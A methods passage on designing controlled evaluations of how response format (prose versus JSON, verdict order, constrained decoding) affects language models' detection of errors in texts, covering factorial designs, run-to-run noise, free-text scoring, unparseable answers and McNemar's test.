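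Even an irrelevant document can appear to supply knowledge. In another test, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the source for a different item. The share of known errors it found rose from 61 to 76 per cent, but its false complaints also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Both rose because the judge objected to more of the text. The correct source raised detection to 92 per cent and reduced false complaints to 7.5. A second model matched the objections to the known errors, so the detection figures depend partly on how lenient it was.

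## How to control for format in an evaluation

The two ointment prompts differ in their wording, their response format and how much room they leave for a calculation. A controlled evaluation varies these factors separately, uses the same texts each time, and repeats each test often enough to tell a real effect from chance.

### Choosing the texts

Every condition should use the same flawed and sound texts. The easiest way to get both is to write each passage twice, once with the error and once without, which keeps the topic, length and style the same.

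Inserted errors are convenient, but models often detect them more easily than their own mistakes. Records of real corrections are another source of test items. *LeanReviewBench* took its items from the development histories of 18 mathematical projects, which sometimes preserve a statement both before and after its repair. Six models judged the same 110 flawed and 87 sound items with each of two prompts, so easier items can't explain a gap between a model's two scores. The prompt's effect varied between models, which is a reason to test several.

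The sound texts need checking as carefully as the flawed ones. In *LeanReviewBench*, GPT-6 Astra proposed the labels and a person reviewed only the uncertain cases, so Astra's confident mistakes could remain in the labels. If a text labeled sound contains a real error, a model that finds it is wrongly marked as raising a false alarm. This would penalize free-form responses most, because they give a model the most room to raise objections.

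### Changing one factor at a time

The task wording should be the same in every condition, for example "Check this passage for errors. It may not contain any," so that only the closing instruction or the software settings change. Six conditions cover the main differences between a free-form response and a bare has_error field.

| Condition | Form of the answer | Compare with | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|
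| Prose | An explanation in ordinary prose | | |
| Converted prose | The same prose, turned into a has_error value by a second call | Prose | Converting the answer |
| Requested JSON | An explanation field, then has_error | Converted prose | Asking for JSON |
| Enforced JSON | The same fields, with constrained decoding | Requested JSON | The constraint |
| Verdict first | The same fields in reverse order, enforced | Enforced JSON | The order |
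| Verdict only | has_error alone, enforced | Verdict first | Having to explain |

Converted prose is the most important condition here because it lets the model reason without a required format but still produces the same field as the JSON conditions. In mathematics, this approach recovered much of the lost accuracy. The second call, which converts the prose, should not receive the original passage, because it might find the error itself, and the error would be wrongly counted as found in the first answer. The second call also needs an "unclear" option for prose that expresses only vague doubts.

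An open question such as "What do you make of this passage?" needs its own comparison. A researcher can ask it twice, once requesting an answer in prose and once requesting a JSON object with only a "comment" field. Adding a has_error field would be less fair, because the field's name would prompt the model to look for errors.

A model that tends to answer "false" when it is unsure will miss errors if the field is called has_error, but raise false alarms if it is called is_correct. Running both versions on part of the set would show whether the model is biased towards the word "false" or the verdict "no error".

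The effect of one factor can depend on another, so an evaluation has to test some factors in combination. Suppose a model without a thinking phase detects 70 per cent of errors when it explains first and 50 per cent when it gives its verdict first. With thinking on, it detects 78 and 76 per cent (all four figures are invented). Giving the verdict first lowers detection by 20 points without thinking and by 2 points with it, and the average drop of 11 points would describe neither case.

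*The Paradox of Robustness* used this kind of factorial design, which pairs every setting of one factor with every setting of the other. It tested whether emotional stories sway models that apply fixed rules, such as a minimum credit score for a loan. The researchers kept or removed the rules against considering such stories, and put the story in its own block or among the facts of the case. They ran each combination 20 times per case on eight models. The table gives the change in the approval rate, in percentage points, when an emotional story replaced a neutral one.

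| | Story in its own block | Story among the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Rules kept | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| Rules removed | −0.3 | +2.4 |

Moving the story among the facts added 1.9 points with the rules and 2.7 without them, an average of 2.3. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 0.8 points. None of the four changes was statistically significant, but the same calculation can be used for detection rates.

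Running the six error-detection conditions with thinking both on and off makes twelve conditions. For 400 texts and five repeats, that requires 20,000 first calls and 4,000 conversions. A smaller study could begin with converted prose and the format of interest, and add the conditions in between only if the results for those two differ.

### Measuring noise

A model can change its verdict even with the same prompt and settings. *Pinned and Still Unstable* measured how often this happens when models judge which of two responses is better. Four judges were given the same material ten times at temperature 0. The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs with different verdicts, averaged over all items.

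Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate was 4.9 per cent on one benchmark and 5.3 per cent on another. Across judges and benchmarks, the rate ranged from 0.13 to 9.7 per cent. The flips were concentrated in a minority of close cases. In the cases where Gemini ever changed its verdict, two runs disagreed about 40 per cent of the time. A change from a win to a tie also counted as a flip, so yes/no verdicts might flip less often.

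Researchers should compare how many verdicts change between formats with how many change between repeated runs of one format. If has_error verdicts varied as much as Gemini's, two identical runs on 200 texts would differ on about ten. Ten changed verdicts between JSON and prose would then be no evidence of a format effect.

Totals are much more stable than single verdicts. Gemini's flips nearly cancelled out, and all ten runs gave the same set of top models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends at least five runs, but repeats can't replace a larger set of texts. Ten runs on 20 passages give a precise result for those passages but little evidence about others.

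The conditions should also run in a mixed order over the same period. Claude Opus 5 rejected only about half as many flawed mechanics problems in a run done a day after the others. If each format had run on a different day, the drop would have looked like a large format effect.

### Scoring free text

Before seeing any responses, researchers should write down what a prose answer must say to count as reporting each error. For the ointment passage, a response should count only if it says that 85 per cent is wrong for 30 out of 40. A complaint about the small number of patients may be reasonable, but it does not identify this error.

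A bare has_error field can't show whether the model found the right error, since "true" does not say what is wrong. Requiring the right error in prose but accepting any "true" in the field would favour the field. Using two scores avoids this bias. The first records whether the answer reports an error, and applies to every condition. The second records whether the answer names the right error, and applies wherever the model had to explain. *LeanReviewBench* requires an explanation with every "misaligned" verdict, so the second score can be used with a structured format too.

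Graders should not know which condition an answer came from. A grader who expects JSON to do badly may be more generous to a vague remark in prose. Removing the brackets and field names helps, but length and style can still reveal the format. An assistant could copy each objection onto a separate line and shuffle the lines from all the conditions, so that graders judge the objections one by one.

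Some responses correct an error without mentioning it. A model might summarise the ointment passage as "30 of 40 patients recovered, or 75 per cent" and never say that the passage gives another figure. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 3,146 flawed questions, most with images, and did not ask the models to look for flaws. It credited a model with detection only if the model explicitly said that something was wrong with the input, so silent corrections counted as misses.

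A model's explanation may silently correct an error by giving the right figure without saying that the original was wrong. Scoring this as a miss makes sense if the user needs a warning. But if the question is whether the format hid knowledge, a silent correction is evidence that the model had the right figure. The best solution is to put silent corrections in their own category and report the results with and without them. Otherwise the choice of scoring rule could create or remove a difference between formats, because silent corrections can't appear in a yes/no field.

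Li and colleagues found that reasoning models often identified a flaw while reasoning but left it out of the final answer. Graders should score the final answer and separately record any flaw the model mentions only in its visible reasoning.

*MMPCBench* also scores each diagnosis from 0 to 2, depending on whether it identifies the root cause. This score covers only the flaws that a model detected. GPT-5.1 detected 31.7 per cent of the flaws, but its diagnoses averaged 1.79. The Qwen3-VL models detected 53 to 60 per cent and diagnosed them less precisely. A single combined score would hide this difference. Because every item is flawed, the benchmark can't show whether the Qwen3-VL models also flag sound questions more often.

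Three models graded the answers, and a majority vote decided whether each answer had detected the error. On 180 answers that people also graded, the models agreed with them 78 per cent of the time. This agreement is high enough to find large differences, but many format effects are only a few percentage points. If the graders make more mistakes on prose than on JSON, their mistakes alone could produce an effect of that size. So people should check a sample from every condition, and the report should give the agreement for each one.

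### Why counting errors is misleading

Counting the errors a model reports is easier than checking what they are. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) shows that relying on the count can be badly misleading. The study used 123 four-sentence passages from English learners' essays, each with three to seven known errors. Six models listed the errors and gave a total. The response format was the same throughout, but some prompts stated an error count that was correct, two too high or two too low.

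The count score compares the number of reported errors, *R*, with the true number, *N*:

Count score = 2 × min(*R*, *N*) / (*R* + *N*)

One passage had four errors, including "theirselves". When the prompt did not include the number of errors, GPT-4o reported only "theirselves", for a count score of 2 × 1/5, or 0.4. When the prompt gave the number incorrectly as six, GPT-4o reported "theirselves" and five things that were not errors, including spaces that the passage did not contain. Its count score rose to 2 × 4/10, or 0.8, although it had still found only one of the four errors.

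The table compares the count score with a score for overlap between the reported and true errors. Each cell gives the result when the prompt doesn't state the number of errors, then the result when it states the correct number.

| Model | Count score | Overlap with true errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.814 → 0.996 | 0.364 → 0.375 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.582 → 0.988 | 0.201 → 0.202 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.858 → 0.999 | 0.434 → 0.461 |
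| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.758 → 0.993 | 0.277 → 0.509 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.702 → 0.696 | 0.269 → 0.253 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.582 → 0.599 | 0.246 → 0.342 |

When the prompt gave the number of errors, GPT-5.4's count score rose from poor to nearly perfect, but it got no better at identifying the errors. Without the number, it had reported about seven too many per passage, and the number gave it a stopping point. The two Gemini models mostly ignored the number.

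Claude Sonnet 4.6 did improve on overlap, perhaps partly because it reported fewer errors. The overlap score penalises false reports more heavily than missed errors, and all six models had their highest overlap when the prompt gave a number that was too low. Even a score that checks the errors themselves can therefore reward a shorter list, so it is better to report detections and false reports separately.

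The overlap scores are rough because software had to match short descriptions to places in the passage. It could not match 21 per cent of the descriptions and counted those as wrong. Yang therefore ran another test on 83 passages, in which the models wrote out the corrected text. On average, telling the models the correct number raised their count score by 0.22 and their correction score by only 0.04.

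A response format can contain the same kind of hint. A form with three numbered spaces for errors suggests there are three, and "describe the error" suggests there is one. Yang did not test such forms, but a comparison of formats should avoid them or give the same hint in every condition.

### Unreadable answers

An answer that fails to parse may still contain the right verdict, as with MiniMax-M3 in *EHR-Bench*. The model judged whether 872 candidates suited a job, and 574 of its answers did not parse as JSON. Its accuracy depends almost entirely on how those answers are scored.

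| Treatment of unreadable answers | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 237 of 872 | 27.2% |
| Leave them out | 237 of 298 | 79.5% |
| Recover the verdicts with a text search | 611 of 872 | 70.1% |

The benchmark used the first treatment, which ranked MiniMax-M3 last of twelve models on verdicts. With the recovered verdicts, the model would have ranked ninth. Leaving out the unreadable answers would have overstated its accuracy, because its readable answers were correct more often than its unreadable ones.

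Counting unreadable answers as wrong makes sense when testing a model for a product that can't use them. In a study of whether JSON weakens a model's judgment, it would give badly misleading results, because MiniMax-M3's problem was mostly with writing JSON. The other eleven models produced readable JSON at least 97.8 per cent of the time.

*EHR-Bench* counts an unreadable answer as "no" in a separate yes/no task. Applied to a has_error field, the same rule would record every unreadable answer as "no error". Suppose a model detects 80 per cent of errors and raises false alarms on 20 per cent of sound texts, but one answer in ten is unreadable. Its measured rates would fall to 72 and 18 per cent. Both rates would also fall if the model had become more reluctant to report errors.

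Software can also fail to extract a verdict from free text. This happened with about 24 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in an early test for *Pinned and Still Unstable*. Many of the answers repeated themselves until they hit the limit of 4,096 tokens, before reaching a verdict. The researcher had set the thinking allowance to its minimum, which probably caused the repetition.

The JSON schema that removed nearly all these failures put an explanation before the verdict, so it did not force an early answer. An explanation that repeated itself inside a JSON field would also have reached the limit, so the schema seems to have changed how the model wrote as well as how software read the output. A fair comparison with prose would need to give the model a normal thinking allowance in both conditions.

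For each condition, researchers should separately count answers that parsed, answers that did not parse but had a recoverable verdict, refusals, and answers that were cut off. They should choose the main scoring rule in advance and show how the result changes under other rules.

### Testing the difference

Because each text appears in every condition, researchers can compare the verdicts text by text. McNemar's test does this for two conditions. The table shows invented results for 200 flawed texts.

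| | Structured verdict catches the error | Structured verdict misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Free form catches the error | 90 | 40 |
| Free form misses it | 10 | 60 |

The detection rate is 65 per cent in free form and 50 per cent with the structured verdict. The 150 texts with the same result in both formats say nothing about which format is better, so the test uses only the other 50. If format made no difference, they should split about evenly. With *b* texts caught only in free form and *c* caught only by the structured verdict, the test statistic is:

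(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (40 − 10)² / 50 = 18

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. Chance alone would produce a value of 18 or more about twice in 100,000 tests. The detection rate is 15 points higher in free form, with a 95 per cent interval of about 8 to 22 points.

When the result changes for only a few texts, an exact calculation is safer than this formula. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 10 problems only in prose and 3 only in JSON. The exact test gives the probability that 13 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, which is about 9 per cent.

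A significant gain on flawed texts may only reflect a lower reporting threshold. Suppose the same model also checks 200 sound texts and raises false alarms on 12 of them with the structured verdict. Two possible results in free form have very different meanings:

- It raises 40 false alarms, so the rate goes from 6 to 20 per cent. Sensitivity (*d*′) falls from 1.55 to 1.23.
- It raises 14 false alarms, a rate of 7 per cent. Sensitivity rises to 1.86, which is a real improvement in detection.

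McNemar's test gives 18 for the flawed texts in both cases. Researchers should run it on the sound texts as well and report the results together.

The test needs one verdict per text in each format. Counting five runs on the same text as five separate texts would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Instead, researchers can calculate how often the model reports an error in each text under each format, average the difference between formats across texts, and resample whole texts to get a confidence interval. If several errors come from the same manuscript, or a flawed passage is paired with an error-free version, the resampling should keep them together.

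### When there is no difference

*The Paradox of Robustness* detected no difference between JSON and free text in an experiment planned for 5,760 decisions. The plan combined eight models, nine cases, two kinds of story and two formats, and repeated each combination 20 times. In one case, the rules required a credit score of 680 and the applicant had 672, so the model should refuse the loan however sad the applicant's story was.

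To control for length, the researchers kept the neutral stories within 10 per cent of the length of the emotional ones. They also changed the facts in some cases, for example by raising the score to 700, and the models gave the new correct decision 82 per cent of the time. The models could therefore usually change their decisions when the facts required it.

The emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.8 points in free text (interval −4.2 to +2.8) and by −0.5 points in JSON (−4.0 to +2.9). The researchers had decided that changes of up to 3 points either way were too small to matter, but both intervals extend beyond that range. If the two results are treated as independent, the interval for the difference between formats is roughly 5 points either way. The experiment makes a large effect unlikely, but it can't rule out one of 3 or 4 points.

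The study measured how much stories sway decisions and did not compare how often the decisions were correct in each format. A format could make a model less accurate with both kinds of story without changing this measure. About 4 per cent of the JSON decisions were missing, compared with none in free text. For about a fifth of the free-text answers, software found the decision by taking the first match, which could misread "I cannot approve this" as an approval.

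To show that format makes no difference in error detection, a study needs enough texts to rule out an effect that would matter. If the verdict changes between formats on 10 per cent of flawed texts, an interval of 3 points either way requires about 430 flawed texts. If it changes on 25 per cent, as in the invented McNemar example, the same interval requires about 1,070.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a claim about format:

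- both prompts and schemas in full, with the model version, dates, thinking setting and output limit
- the number of flawed and sound texts, and who checked the labels
- the detection and false-alarm rates in each condition, and how many verdicts changed in each direction
- the number of repeats, and how often the verdict changed within one format
- the rules for scoring prose, including silent corrections, and how well the graders agreed with people
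- the unreadable answers in each condition, and the results under other ways of counting them

The raw answers should be available too, since several apparent format effects have turned out to be scoring mistakes.

Not every evaluation needs all these conditions. If a journal wants to know how many flawed manuscripts its screening software will miss, it should test the format the software uses, with the same schema, parser and thinking allowance, and treat unreadable answers as the software does. A better result with prose answers would matter only if the journal were willing to change the software.

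The share of flawed texts should also be realistic. Suppose 50 of 1,000 manuscripts are flawed, and the model performs as in the first of the two invented cases. The structured verdict would catch 25 of the flawed manuscripts and wrongly flag 57 sound ones. The free-form response would catch about 33 and wrongly flag 190. Whether catching about eight more flawed manuscripts is worth 133 more false alarms depends on how long an editor takes to check each flagged manuscript.

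An evaluation of what a model can do should test more than the deployed format. If the journal's software misses half of the errors, that result only shows how the model performs in that format. Evaluators should have the model work through the same manuscripts in prose before concluding that it can't find the errors.
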